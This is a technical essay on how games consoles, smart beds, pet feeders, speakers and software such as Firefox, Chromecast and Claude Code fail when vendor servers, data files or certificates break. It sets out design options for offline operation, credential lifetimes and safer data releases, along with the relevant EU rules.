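A game console should cope better than a smart speaker when its vendor's servers fail, because the game is on the console or on a disc. Windows Central's *This weekend's Xbox outage put Microsoft's DRM back in the spotlight*, written after an earlier outage in May 2022, explains how Xbox consoles also store game licences. (DRM, digital rights management, is software that checks whether a customer may use a file.) A player names one console as "home", and that console receives an offline licence that never expires for each digital game. Some games get this licence at installation and others only at first launch. On any other console, the player's licences need a connection to Microsoft's servers. Disc games take their licence from the disc, though some older ones may need to download compatibility settings when first run on a newer console.

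Under this design, a failure of the licence servers should stop games on second consoles but leave most games on home consoles working. The outage that began on the evening of 26 July 2026, American time, had wider effects. Players couldn't sign in, list the games they owned or start them, and some found that their discs didn't work either. *Microsoft Vows To Fix Xbox Licensing Glitch After 16-Hour Gaming Outage* (Harper, 2026) and *“This is unacceptable,” Xbox CTO apologizes for its huge 16-hour outage* (Corden, 2026) put its length at 16 hours, but the exact figure is uncertain. TheSixthAxis' *Xbox CTO pins Xbox Network downtime on external “licensing service”* reports that Microsoft's status page later gave the start as 4:10 AM British time. Microsoft announced the restoration at 2:30 PM Pacific, which implies an outage of a little over 18 hours. Service returned to some regions hours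 before others, so the length also varied between players.

Scott Van Vliet, Xbox's chief technology officer, published a first explanation that evening, which TheSixthAxis reprints. A licensing service "that sits outside of XBOX, but which XBOX depends upon" had begun to fail. This broke some sign-ins and many *entitlement checks*, which confirm whether a player has the right to use a game. Some game publishers and stores relied on the same service, so certain games failed while others ran. Engineers isolated the failing part and moved traffic to healthy systems. Xbox's status page at first showed everything running normally, as Google's had in 2020.

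None of that explained why disc games failed. Two days later Van Vliet told The Verge that "disc-based entitlement checks should not prevent players from accessing their games" (reported in Zwiezen, *Xbox Outage Shouldn't Have Screwed With Discs Says Company*, 2026). Disc games do go through a licence check, but an outage or a missing connection shouldn't make it fail. Some consoles could not correctly use their "saved entitlements", which Xbox's offline mode also relies on. TechSpot's *Microsoft still doesn't know why the Xbox outage stopped some physical games* (2026) noted at the time that Microsoft had not said which consoles or games were affected, or why a valid disc wasn't enough.

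In a fuller account on 10 August, *Microsoft update on recent XBOX outage*, Van Vliet wrote that an update had left parts of the licensing service unresponsive. Xbox needed that service for sharing games through a home console, games from its Game Pass subscription and some uses on PCs. A bug in the console software then "caused other license checks to also fail when that first service went down". The post doesn't mention discs and places the incident "last week", but Velasco (2026), in *Major Xbox Bug Fix Rolling Out This Week After Outage Chaos*, and Windows Central's *The Xbox CTO's transparency regarding Xbox's outage is refreshing* both take it to be about the July outage and the problems with discs. That reading fits Van Vliet's earlier comments on saved entitlements.

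If this explanation is right, the consoles had the licences they needed but failed to use them because an unrelated check got no answer. Microsoft hasn't said how the bug worked. One check may have held up the others, or a routine may have treated any failed check as a failure of all of them. Zwiezen also mentions reports of disc games that wouldn't run on offline consoles. These are harder to explain, because an offline console can't reach the licensing service on an ordinary day either. Perhaps those players disconnected only after the trouble began, when their consoles were already in a bad state.

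The expiry formula illustrates how an outage of this length could cause a growing share of installations to fail, but it doesn't explain the Xbox event. Microsoft has not published the lifetimes of the credentials involved. If the offline licences still never expire, their lifetime L is infinite and the formula predicts no failures among them. The formula also assumes that a program with a valid licence will use it, but on some consoles programs did not.

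Microsoft ended the outage on its servers, but the bug was on the consoles, so each console needed an update. The update began to roll out on 10 August and became mandatory on 17 August. Consoles kept offline wouldn't receive it, although saved licences matter most for offline play. Microsoft is also moving the licensing service, which the consoles depend on, to the Xbox team.

### Longer lifetimes and slower revocation

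Longer-lived tokens would keep software working through longer outages, but they would also stay usable for longer after *revocation*. Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential before its expiry date because someone has stolen it or its holder has lost the right to use it. A server that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will accept a revoked token until it expires.

Under this formula, no installation fails in an outage shorter than (1 − r)L, but a stolen token can work for as long as L. A vendor that wants its products to survive any two-week outage on stored credentials must therefore accept that a stolen one might work for two weeks or more. The cameras that still accepted the same sign-in after 48 hours in Ganiuly and colleagues' tests could have kept their apps signed in through an outage as long as Xbox's, but they would also have accepted a stolen sign-in for that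 long.

Renewing a token early only modestly increases how long a thief can use a stolen copy. If a thief copies a 24-hour token at a random moment, the token has 12 hours left on average when the program renews at expiry, and 18 hours when it renews at half-life, because the tokens in use are newer. The maximum is 24 hours either way. Renewal at half-life also cuts the time lost in a 16-hour outage to an eighth of what it would be with renewal at expiry, which seems worth the extra exposure for most products.

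A long licence with frequent renewal, such as the 30-day licence renewed daily, handles cancelled customers fairly well. An installation that stays connected contacts the vendor within a day, is refused and should then delete the old licence. Someone who deliberately disconnects the machine can keep using the program for up to 30 days. The program can't reliably distinguish that person from a paying customer in an outage, so it has to allow both the same amount of time. The Windows Central article on the 2022 outage describes a player who buys a $1 Game Pass trial, downloads hundreds of games and disconnects the console. Without any licence checks, that player could keep the games forever. With a 30-day licence, the games would stop working within a month. A games company can probably tolerate that, but a month is far too long for a dismissed employee's pass to keep working, and even a day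 may be too long.

Google's User ID Service went to the opposite extreme in 2020 by rejecting requests when its account data went out of date. Old data might have admitted a few people whose access had just ended, but rejecting it locked out nearly everyone. If Google's servers had accepted account data up to an hour old, most people who were already signed in might not have noticed the 47-minute failure, and a withdrawn account would have worked for at most an extra hour. New sign-ins would still have failed.

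A vendor can also issue long-lived tokens and send its servers a list of the revoked ones. Few tokens are stolen, so the list is short and each server can store a copy. During an outage, the servers still reject every token on their last copy, but they accept any revoked since then. This works less well when a customer's device does the check, because a thief who controls the device can block new lists. The vendor then has to set a maximum age for the list, which limits how long the device can run without its vendor, just as a token's lifetime does.

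## Deciding what a device does when its vendor cannot be reached

Token lifetimes determine how long an installation can go without its vendor. Designers also have to decide what the heater, motor or bolt does while the vendor is unreachable. If they don't, the device does whatever its code happens to do when no reply arrives, and the owner finds out during an outage.

### Six choices

A designer can choose among six behaviours for each function, and one product may need several of them. The device can stop. It can hold its last state, like a lamp that stays on until someone switches it off. It can return to a safe default set by the manufacturer, such as 16 °C for a heater. It can follow a stored schedule, or accept local control from a button, a keypad or a nearby phone. If the function depends on a check, such as whether a subscription is still running, the device can fail open, which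 means it keeps working without completing the check.

A device that holds its last state may be holding either a target or a command. A thermostat that holds a target of 20 °C keeps switching the boiler on and off, so the room stays comfortable. A remote-controlled switch that holds its last command leaves the boiler burning if that command was "on". Even holding a target can be dangerous if the owner wanted it for only ten minutes.

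In this table, "good" marks a choice that suits an ordinary home, and the other entries give the harm that the choice could do.

| Choice | Door lock | Heater | Pet feeder | Camera | Paid feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | People can't get in, or can't get out | Cold rooms, perhaps burst pipes | Missed meals | No record of a break-in | A paying customer misses a deadline |
| Hold the last state | An unlocked door stays unlocked | Good for a moderate target; a burner left on overheats the house | A motor left running empties the hopper | A camera paused for the evening stays off | Good until the stored licence ends |
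| Safe default | Good: locked from outside, opens by hand from inside | Good if the clock is lost: a moderate fixed temperature | Good if the clock is lost: a normal portion at fixed intervals | Good: record to a memory card | The free version may not open the customer's files |
| Stored schedule | Unlocks for a cleaner who has cancelled | Good | Good | Misses anything outside the set hours | Doesn't apply |
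| Local control | Good: a key or a stored code | Good: a dial | Good: a button on the feeder | An intruder on the home network may switch it off | Doesn't apply |
| Carry on without the check | Admits someone whose access has ended | Good: at worst a lapsed subscriber stays warm | Good: at worst a lapsed subscriber's cat eats | A former housemate can still watch | Good for a limited time: a little unpaid use |

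Most devices need a combination of behaviors. A feeder should dispense food whenever someone presses its button, follow its schedule otherwise, and give a portion every 12 hours if its clock loses the time.

Whether to skip a check is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a person who asks during an outage has lost the right to what they are asking for. Let A be the harm of accepting that person, and R the harm of refusing someone who still has the right. Skipping the check costs pA on average and refusing everyone costs (1 − p)R, so skipping it is cheaper when

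p < R / (A + R)

Suppose a paying customer loses £50 of work if video-editing software refuses to run, while a lapsed customer gets £1 of free editing if it runs. Failing open is then cheaper unless more than 98% of users (50/51) have lapsed. For an office door, suppose a refused employee also loses £50, but admitting a dismissed one could cost £20,000. Failing open is then cheaper only if fewer than about one in 400 people (50/20,050) at the door have been dismissed.

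On an average day, far fewer than one in 400 may have lost their access since the lock last heard from its vendor. But a dismissed employee who can cut the building's internet line can choose when the outage happens, so the average-day rate is a poor estimate of p. That is a good reason for a lock to check passes against a stored list that expires at a maximum age, instead of accepting any pass when the line is down.

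### Eight Sleep, October 2025

Eight Sleep's Pod is a cover that heats and cools a mattress, and a motorised base can raise part of the bed. The app could not control either one without an internet connection, and there were no offline controls, according to The Verge's *Eight sleep smart bed aws outage overheating offline*. When the AWS outage of 20 October 2025 disconnected the beds, customers reported that the beds stayed on the settings active at the time.

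404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* describes owners whose beds were heating at full power, others whose beds were stuck upright, and a woman who had to unplug hers. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) quotes an owner who wrote that one side of the bed "set itself to 110 f" and wouldn't turn down. That is 43 °C, the top of the temperature range given in Slashdot's *Smart Beds Malfunctioned During AWS Outage* (2025), which also mentions flashing lights and unexpected alarms.

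Owners reported overheating, flashing lights and stray alarms. If the beds merely held their last settings, that might explain some of the overheating, but not the lights or alarms. For example, if a server tells a bed to warm up at bedtime and an outage blocks the later command to cool it, the bed stays warm.

Matteo Franceschetti, Eight Sleep's chief executive, wrote that the outage had affected "some of our users", apologised, and promised to make the Pod outage-proof. Amazon declared its services normal at 6:01 that evening, Eastern time, but Eight Sleep still listed some devices and accounts as affected and reported a full recovery on Tuesday. Alexandra Zatarain, a co-founder, told The Verge that the company had begun shipping an "outage mode" that day in response. It would let the app use Bluetooth to turn the Pod on or off, change the temperature and flatten the base. BNN Bloomberg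 also mentions a report from June of an owner who couldn't sleep during an earlier server failure.

Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes Backup Mode, the feature the company delivered. It includes everything Zatarain listed and also lets owners silence sounds and snooze or dismiss an alarm. Eight Sleep rolled out the update gradually to Pods 3, 4 and 5. The first release covered cloud outages, and a second was to cover Wi-Fi failures.

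A Pod that loses Wi-Fi for five minutes enters Backup Mode by itself, but in a cloud outage Eight Sleep's incident team has to switch the mode on for the affected Pods. The company doesn't explain how that instruction reaches a Pod when the cloud is down, or how quickly the team would act at three in the morning, about when the AWS trouble reached American users. An owner with the Wi-Fi release could presumably trigger Backup Mode by switching off the router for five minutes. The base would also work better that way, since it can move to any position in a Wi-Fi failure but can only lie flat in a cloud outage.

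Backup Mode also leaves out the bedtime schedule, so a Pod that is off when the outage begins stays off until someone turns it on. Eight Sleep says it suspends Autopilot, the feature that adjusts the bed through the night, because its servers detect sleep phases, which is plausible. It doesn't explain why the schedule is suspended too, though seven bedtimes and temperatures would fit in a few dozen bytes on the Pod. Local control is an improvement for someone who is awake, but a person asleep in an overheating bed has to wake up to use it.

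### Petlibro, August 2026

Petlibro's feeders already had the stored schedule that Backup Mode lacks, but owners still reported missed meals. Petlibro narrowed its claims as the reports came in. During the outage, it wrote on its status page that saved schedules "continued to operate". A few days later, Wu limited the claim to the vast majority of devices, and in the FAQ Petlibro conceded that offline behaviour "varied depending on the feeder model and device state".

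An article reposted in the forum thread *This feels like bad design* mentions feeders that dispensed nothing, skipped some meals or ran late. TechSpot collected posts from owners of at least three product lines. Brisbin (2026), in *Hungry pets face automatic feeder outage*, reports complaints from customers whose pets went without food while they were away. Ars Technica's *Petlibro accused of “gaslighting” users over smart pet feeder outage* (2026) notes complaints of continuing trouble on 13 August, after the all-clear. One owner in TechSpot's collection had a feeder that was back online but still not dispensing on schedule.

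Clock drift, one of Petlibro's explanations, seems too small to account for the worst reports. A quartz clock that runs slow by 100 parts per million, which is poor for quartz, loses about 14 seconds in 38 hours. A feeder that uses a rougher timer inside its processor, with a 1% error, would lose 23 minutes, so either error would only delay a meal. A feeder that gets the time from the cloud and won't dispense without it would skip meals. Petlibro acknowledges in its FAQ that some models rely more heavily on the cloud for timekeeping, so their scheduled meals may not have continued correctly.

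Some owners may also have believed that their feeder had skipped a meal when it hadn't. Petlibro explains that the app could show a meal as "Unknown" or "Failed" even though the feeder had dispensed it, and that owners could be sure only by checking the bowl or using a camera independent of Petlibro's cloud. But the same gap in the records weakens the company's claim. If its servers received no data from the feeders, it is hard to see how Wu could know what the vast majority had done, unless the feeders kept logs and uploaded them afterwards.

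Resetting a feeder during the outage could make things worse. On most dry-food models, a reset can erase the stored schedule, and the feeder can't get it back from the server until it reconnects. An owner who tried this usual remedy could have left a working feeder without a schedule. Even unplugging a feeder could delay meals. Petnet, the earlier feeder company, had the same problem in its week-long outage of February 2020 and told owners not to turn their feeders off or on, according to Slashdot's *Petnet's Smart Pet Feeder Goes Offline For a Week*. A better design would keep the schedule through a reset of the network settings and erase it only when the owner asks.

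Owners who were away also needed to know that something was wrong. Petlibro sent its outage emails mainly to customers who had recently used the app, but an owner whose feeder had run for months without trouble may not have opened it recently. At 4:06 on the first afternoon, Petlibro announced on its status page that the app had returned to normal, but according to Wu's later timeline, the service kept recovering and crashing all that day. An owner who read the announcement might well have decided not to ring a neighbour.

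In answer to whether it will provide a "truly cloud-independent fail-safe", Petlibro wrote only that it is considering ways to improve the experience.

### Google Home, August 2026

A smart speaker has less to store than a feeder, so its designer mainly has to decide what it should tell its owner. During Google's outage of 17–18 August 2026, affected speakers mostly gave no error message, and smart displays hung on blank screens, according to Schenck. But Derrek Lee, an editor quoted in Android Central's *Google Home outage left Nest devices stuck and unresponsive*, asked for a TV to turn off and heard that something had gone wrong. Lee tried again about a minute later, and the TV turned off after roughly 30 seconds.

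Users also reported failed *routines*, which are sets of actions that run at a chosen time or on a single command. Many routines, such as turning on a lamp at seven, need only a clock and a stored instruction.

Some owners restarted their speakers and routers, and others did a factory reset. These steps often made no difference, and a few displays stayed on a loading screen after the reset. These reports come from user posts, so they can't establish how common the problem was, but they show what people try when a device fails without explanation. Google apologised and said publicly only that it had resolved "an issue impacting various functions".

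A spoken explanation would have taken very little work to add, since at least the Google speaker in Yadav and colleagues' test could play an error message without the cloud. A similar recording, played whenever Google's servers take more than a few seconds to respond, could tell owners that the fault is at Google and that the phone app may still work. Some owners would then have avoided a factory reset.

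Voice control of a lamp can fail even when the speaker maker's cloud is working. Huang, Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes*, trace a command to a lamp that connects to its own manufacturer's cloud. An Amazon Echo speaker streams the recording to Amazon's cloud, which interprets it and sends an instruction to the lamp manufacturer's cloud, which sends it to the lamp. If each cloud is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, voice control of the lamp is down for about 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as if it depended on only one cloud. A lamp that the Echo can reach directly over a local radio link doesn't need the manufacturer's cloud, but voice control still needs Amazon's cloud to interpret the words.

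### Running on stored state

The failures in these products suggest a common remedy, which is to have the vendor's cloud edit the device's instructions and the device carry them out alone. For a feeder, the server sends the complete weekly schedule with a version number. The feeder checks that the schedule makes sense, saves it, and keeps the previous one as a last-known-good copy. It then dispenses food by its own clock, which has a small battery to keep time through a power cut. It logs each meal locally and uploads the log when it can, as Eight Sleep's Backup Mode does with sleep data. After an outage, the feeder and the server compare version numbers, and whichever has the older schedule takes the newer one. If the owner changed both, by button and by app, the designer needs a rule for which change to keep.

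Every temporary instruction should include when it ends and what the device does next. A bed that receives "43 °C until 22:30, then 27 °C" as a single instruction will cool down on time even if the server becomes unreachable at 22:00. If the server is meant to send the second half later, the bed can be stuck at 43 °C all night. Including the ending takes a few extra bytes and makes holding the last state much safer.

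Each kind of stored data also needs its own age limit. A feeding schedule can be good for months. A heating schedule may be an hour off after the clocks change, if the thermostat normally gets that adjustment from the cloud. A weather forecast is useless after a few days, and a list of valid door passes may be too old after a few hours. The designer should decide what the device does when each kind of data expires, because a single "offline" setting for the whole device will be wrong for some of the data.

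Local control by phone, even over Bluetooth, fails if the app has to sign in to the cloud before it opens. During the outage, one Eight Sleep owner complained that the app wouldn't open on a phone or log in on an iPad. "Open the app" is the first item in Eight Sleep's list of what Backup Mode allows. The phone therefore needs a key, issued at setup, that the device can verify by itself. The vendor must also make sure the device rejects withdrawn keys, which the Tuya devices could fail to do.

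Finally, the device has to detect that its vendor cannot be reached, even when the internet connection still works. The best trigger is a few minutes without a valid reply from the server that a function needs, and it should work without any action by the vendor's staff.

### Cloud control and local control

Vendors have good reasons to put control in the cloud. It keeps the hardware cheap, especially for speech recognition. Huang and colleagues cite a 2017 study that ran speech recognition on small hobbyist circuit boards. Accuracy was 91.7% with a vocabulary of two words, 75.3% with ten and 63.5% with thirty. Chips and models have improved since, but a large data centre can still recognise far more than a cheap speaker can. The cloud also lets an owner turn down the heating from another country, which is difficult to do safely if the thermostat has to accept connections from the open internet.

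Faults in the cloud are quicker to fix, too. ETSI (2024), the European telecommunications standards body, notes in its security specification for home devices that a fix can take longer to roll out to devices than to a server. In Xbox's July outage, for example, engineers restored the servers within a day, but the console update began two weeks later. A vendor that checks every command centrally can also cut off a stolen credential at once. Local interfaces have a poor security record by comparison, as Lazzaro and colleagues' replay attacks showed.

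These arguments are strongest for functions that need a lot of computing or a connection from outside the home, and weak for a timer. A cloud relay can carry a message from abroad without also controlling when the heating comes on. A vendor that can change every device within minutes can also break them all just as quickly. An attacker who gets into a central service may reach every customer, while a replay attack requires access to one home's network at a time. Competent engineers can also avoid the replay flaw.

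Local control can keep a device working when its vendor can't be reached. Fingas (2026), in *How to keep your smart home running*, points out that some products communicate through their own hub at home and so can work without the internet. Local control also protects privacy, because a voice command that never leaves the house can't leak from a vendor's servers. And a locally controlled device can outlast its maker. Ars Technica's *After prolonged service outage, Petnet shuts down, citing coronavirus* (2020) reports that Petnet's service failed in February 2020 and again in March, and that the company had shut it down for good by late April. Customers who had asked for help that month couldn't reach anyone. Because the service wasn't coming back, a feeder was useful only for what it could do without it.

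A local hub can also break down, and the household then has to repair it without a team of engineers, but the failure affects only that household and a spare hub solves it. Local control doesn't guarantee privacy either, since a device can respond to a local button and still send its maker a record of every press. A more serious objection to local control is that nobody supplies security updates once the vendor is gone, so a device that stays on the network for another ten years may become a danger to other devices. The owner can disconnect it and keep using it only if it works offline.

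On balance, the harm a few hours' outage would cause is a better guide than a general preference for local or cloud control. Heating, feeding, opening a door and switching off anything hot should work locally. Voice commands, remote viewing and sleep analysis can reasonably wait until the cloud service returns. Supporting both means the vendor must secure and test two control paths, and the less-used one tends to become unreliable unless someone tests it regularly.

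### What European rules require

Clause 5.9 of the European standard EN 303 645, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, covers outages. ETSI's matching technical specification, TS 103 645, lists three provisions under that clause. Manufacturers should build in resilience to data network and power failures. Devices should "remain operating and locally functional" when they lose network access, and recover cleanly after a power cut. They should also reconnect in an orderly way. All three provisions are recommendations, since ETSI uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. The standard as a whole is also voluntary, as Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI) confirms in *Consumer IoT*.

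The second provision refers only to a loss of network access, but the beds, feeders and speakers in these three outages generally still had a working network and had lost only the server at the other end. ENISA's recommendation, also non-binding, explicitly covers failure of the cloud itself. ETSI's clause states a broader aim of keeping outages from affecting users, and a manufacturer who followed that aim would prepare for both kinds of failure. The specification's section on software updates also describes a useful minimum, in which a thermostat keeps a reasonable temperature and a smart lock still locks and unlocks.

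The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding law. Its Annex I, reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, requires products to "protect the availability of essential and basic functions, also after an incident". The European Union's *Article 6 Requirements for products with digital elements* (2024) makes compliance with that part a condition of sale. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The Cyber Resilience Act*). Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026), and its product requirements apply from December 2027 (Stanislavova, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A developer's post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, gives the day as the 11th.

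| Rule | What it asks | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 303 645, clause 5.9 | Keep working locally without a network; recover cleanly | No | Current version adopted 11 September 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Report exploited vulnerabilities | Yes | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Protect essential and basic functions, also after an incident | Yes, as a condition of sale | From 11 December 2027 |

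The Act treats a manufacturer's cloud software as part of the product if the product can't perform one of its functions without that software. The Act's introduction gives remote control of smart home devices as an example. The Act doesn't cover cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so it would probably cover Eight Sleep's own server programs but not the Amazon database they use. Smart locks, baby monitors and alarm systems face a stricter assessment before sale.

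It is less clear how much the availability clause demands in an ordinary outage. The Act takes its definition of "incident" from an earlier directive, which covers events that compromise the availability of services, so an outage without an attacker seems to qualify. But the clause doesn't list the essential and basic functions of any product. Turning off the heat in a bed and dispensing a scheduled meal are strong candidates. A speaker that mainly answers voice commands is a harder case, because its basic function may be the one that needs the cloud. Standards may settle some of this, and the first to support the Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The clause is a condition of sale, so it will do little for the feeders and beds that people already own.

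## When the vendor sends bad data or a certificate expires

A stored schedule or settings file can keep a device working during an outage, but the file came from the vendor. A bad file can make many devices fail in the same way.

### How one bad file becomes many faults

A program downloads a file from its vendor, often each time it starts. Its programmers assumed the file's format would never change, so they wrote no code to handle a different one. When someone at the vendor changes the format, the program crashes while reading the file. If the program saved the file before reading it, the bad copy is still on the disk at the next start, and the program crashes again.

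The vendor can repair this centrally only if a broken installation can still fetch and apply the correction, which may depend on the order of two steps in the code. If the program downloads the latest file before reading it, it will recover at the first launch after the vendor corrects the file. If it reads its stored copy first, it will crash before it can download the correction. If it does both at once, it will recover only if it downloads and saves the correction before it crashes, which is why using a network cable improved the odds for CrowdStrike's customers.

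An expired certificate can do the same damage even if the vendor sends nothing. A program that checks dates rejects the certificate as soon as it expires. A certificate that all installations share expires everywhere at once, whereas sign-in tokens usually expire at different times. Keeping a local copy doesn't help, because the copy has the same expiry date.

### Claude Code, 7 January 2026

On 7 January 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's local AI agent for programmers, began to crash at startup with the error "Invalid Version: 2.1.0 (2026-01-07)". A diagnosis from the GitHub issue, which a commenter copied into sneilan1's Hacker News thread *Claude Code CLI was broken*, traces the crash to the changelog, the public list of what each version changed. The program kept a downloaded copy and sorted its headings by version number. Earlier headings were bare numbers such as 2.0.76, but the newest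 also had a date in brackets, which the code that compares version numbers could not read.

Version 2.1.0 came out that day, but people who had not updated crashed too, because all versions downloaded the same changelog. Several commenters were surprised that Anthropic had not started the program once before releasing it. Another, eterm, pointed out that such a test might have passed, because the new version would have downloaded the old changelog, which was still fine. To catch the fault, a tester would have had to try the new changelog with the versions people already had.

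An edit removed the date from the file about two hours later. By then, users in sneilan1's thread had shared two local fixes. The first changed four lines of the installed program so that it ignored the date. The second replaced the stored changelog with a read-only, one-line file, presumably so that the program couldn't overwrite it with the bad version. The read-only file would also block good changelogs, so anyone who forgot about it may have stopped getting new release notes.

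Commenters treated the crash as over once the file was corrected, which suggests that the program could fetch a new copy even with a bad one on disk. But the edit fixed only the file, not the code that reads it. In a later copy of the changelog, Anthropic uses bare version numbers again and lists no fix to that code in the entries for versions 2.1.4 to 2.1.37. A fix may have come earlier or gone unlisted. If the code wasn't fixed, another date in a heading could have caused the same crash.

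A bug in the program itself was easier to contain in April. According to a status notice preserved by IsDown (2026), version 2.1.120 crashed when a user resumed an earlier session. Anthropic set automatic updates to return affected machines to 2.1.119 at their next check. This could work because the program still started normally if the user didn't resume a session.

### Facebook's software kit, May and July 2020

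Many companies include Facebook's software development kit (SDK) in their iPhone apps, which gives them ready-made code for functions such as logging in with a Facebook account. In May 2020, Spotify, Pinterest, TikTok and other apps that contained the SDK crashed every time they opened. Bugsnag (2020), which collects crash reports for app makers, worked out that the SDK fetches configuration data from Facebook as it starts, and that Facebook had changed the format of that data.

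In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2020), Facebook blamed the crashes on a change in "a new release of Facebook". The companies whose apps had crashed could do nothing to stop them. A source told The Verge that Facebook had ended the crashes by disabling a configuration update on its servers.

It happened again two months later. Gizmodo Australia (2020) puts the first errors at 10:53 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 9 July, and they continued well into Friday morning. Facebook acknowledged the problem that morning and announced a fix several hours later, according to The Washington Times (2020). 9to5Mac (2020) reported that users could open Spotify in airplane mode, but the app crashed again as soon as the phone reconnected.

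The apps crashed on fresh data from Facebook, and the airplane-mode trick suggests that nothing harmful stayed on the phone. That would explain why, once Facebook corrected the data, the apps worked at the next launch without an update.

By then, Facebook had already released version 7.0.1 of the kit, which could handle bad configuration data, and had added "fuzz" tests, which feed a program unexpected values to see whether it crashes. The changelog lists that version before one dated 23 June, so it was available at least two weeks before the July crash. But a repair to the kit reaches a phone only after the developer rebuilds the app with it and the user installs the update. Many of the apps that crashed in July probably still contained an older kit, though the repair may have missed that error. Developers couldn't easily drop the kit, either. *Another Facebook SDK Crash* (2020) quotes a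 developer's complaint that Facebook's policy required apps to use it if they offered Facebook login.

### Firefox, May 2019

Firefox loads an add-on, such as an ad blocker, only if Mozilla, the browser's maker, has signed it. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that the signature depends on a chain of three certificates. Each add-on has its own certificate, and Mozilla signs nearly all of these with a single intermediate certificate. It signs the intermediate with a root certificate built into Firefox. The intermediate expired just after 01:00 UTC on 4 May 2019, although *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* (Mooney, 2019) gives the time as midnight.

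Most of the more than 15,000 add-ons became invalid at that moment, but users lost them gradually, because each copy of Firefox checks its add-ons about once every 24 hours, on its own schedule. Mozilla used the delay to send out an instruction to skip the check. It began sending the repair at 2:44 a.m. Pacific time, nearly nine hours after the expiry. Firefox looked for repairs every six hours, so a browser that stayed online would have received this one about 12 hours after the expiry on average. Without the instruction, about half of those browsers would have lost their add-ons by then.

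Mozilla fixed the add-ons by issuing a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, so the existing signatures matched it. Signing every add-on again would have taken too long, and users would have had to update many of them by hand. Firefox tries different chains of certificates until one works, so the old add-ons became valid as soon as it had the new certificate. Mozilla delivered that certificate inside a special add-on, which it signed with the new certificate so that Firefox would run it. Issuing the certificate took much of the night. An engineer had to drive to the secure site that housed the root key, and the first few attempts weren't quite right.

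Mozilla sent the certificate through Studies, a system for running experiments on users' browsers, because it was the fastest route available. Studies didn't reach people who had turned it off or had disabled telemetry (reports on how they use the browser). It also missed users of Firefox on Android, users of very old versions, and users on some networks that inspect encrypted traffic. Most of these people could get the certificate later in an ordinary browser update. In its running log of the incident, Mozilla told people on versions 47 to 60 to install a repair extension themselves. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) reports that the company released eight versions of the special add-on and six browser updates, some of which corrected defects in earlier ones.

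Some users also lost data from their add-ons, including one that keeps accounts separate, and Mozilla found no way to prevent this. Others turned on telemetry just to get the repair, so Mozilla collected data it didn't want and then deleted it.

Mozilla had not forgotten the expiry date. According to Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, the teams that signed add-ons knew about it and had already generated a replacement, but they believed that Firefox ignored the dates. The browser teams had switched off date checks for the add-ons' own certificates after an earlier incident, and may not have realised that Firefox still checked the intermediate. Nobody had tested the browser with its clock set forward. (The existing replacement evidently couldn't solve the problem, since Mozilla had to issue another that night. Perhaps it had a different name or key and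 would have suited only new add-ons.)

### Chromecast, March 2025

A Chromecast plays video or music that its owner sends from a phone. On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts and the Chromecast Audio began failing with an "untrusted device" error. Thomson (2025) reports that users traced the fault to a ten-year Google intermediate certificate that had expired at 16:44 UTC that day. Google (2025) said on its support forum two days later that it had identified the cause, but its updates there don't mention a certificate.

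Google's first post, on 10 March, told owners not to factory-reset their devices. Many already had, including one who wrote that Google's troubleshooting page had recommended it. After a reset, the owner has to set up the device again with the Google Home app, and that no longer worked. One user got around the problem by changing the phone's date to 7 March, which suggests the app compared the certificate's dates with the phone's clock.

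Owners who had not reset their devices needed to do little or nothing. Google began sending out new firmware on 13 March and expected it to reach everyone the next day. Unplugging a device could make it fetch the update sooner, according to 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* (2025). Reset devices also needed a new version of the Home app, which didn't reach all users until 20 March. The failure therefore lasted about five days for devices that had not been reset and up to 11 for those that had, and at least one owner bought a rival product in the meantime.

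The expired certificate stopped people from playing anything, but evidently the devices could still update their firmware. Google might have been unable to repair them remotely if the update system had needed the same certificate.

| Case | Trigger | Reach | Repair route | Time to repair | Left needing local repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, January 2026 | A date in a changelog heading | People starting the program, on old and new versions | An edit to the changelog | About 2 hours | Probably only people with a workaround to undo |
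| Facebook SDK, July 2020 | Unexpected configuration data | Spotify, Pinterest, Tinder and other iPhone apps | A change on Facebook's servers | Overnight and into the morning | Apparently nobody |
| Firefox, May 2019 | An expired certificate | Millions of users | A new certificate sent through Studies, then browser updates | Under 9 hours to send, 6 to 12 more to reach most users | People on versions 47 to 60 |
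| Chromecast, March 2025 | An expired certificate | Two older models | New firmware, and a new phone app for reset devices | 5 days, or up to 11 after a reset | Owners who had reset their devices |

### A safer way to release data

Vendors usually test new code before release, but they often treat a settings file or a changelog as harmless text. Any file that an installed program reads also needs a release procedure.

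Before publishing the file, the vendor should check it against a written format and open it with every version of the program still in use. The program should check the file again after downloading it. The program's check isn't enough on its own, because it protects only installations recent enough to include it, as Facebook's customers found. If the format has to change, the vendor can publish the new file at a new address and leave the old one where older versions of the program expect it.

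A program also needs a last-known-good copy that a bad download can't overwrite. It should store the new file separately and replace the old copy only after it has read the new file and run normally for a minute or so. If it crashes twice before then, it should go back to the old copy and stop using the new one. The replacement should happen in a single step, so that a crash can't leave half a file. In July 2025, after corruption problems, Anthropic changed Claude Code to replace its configuration file in a single step. A few weeks earlier, it had fixed a bug that reset the file whenever it contained invalid data.

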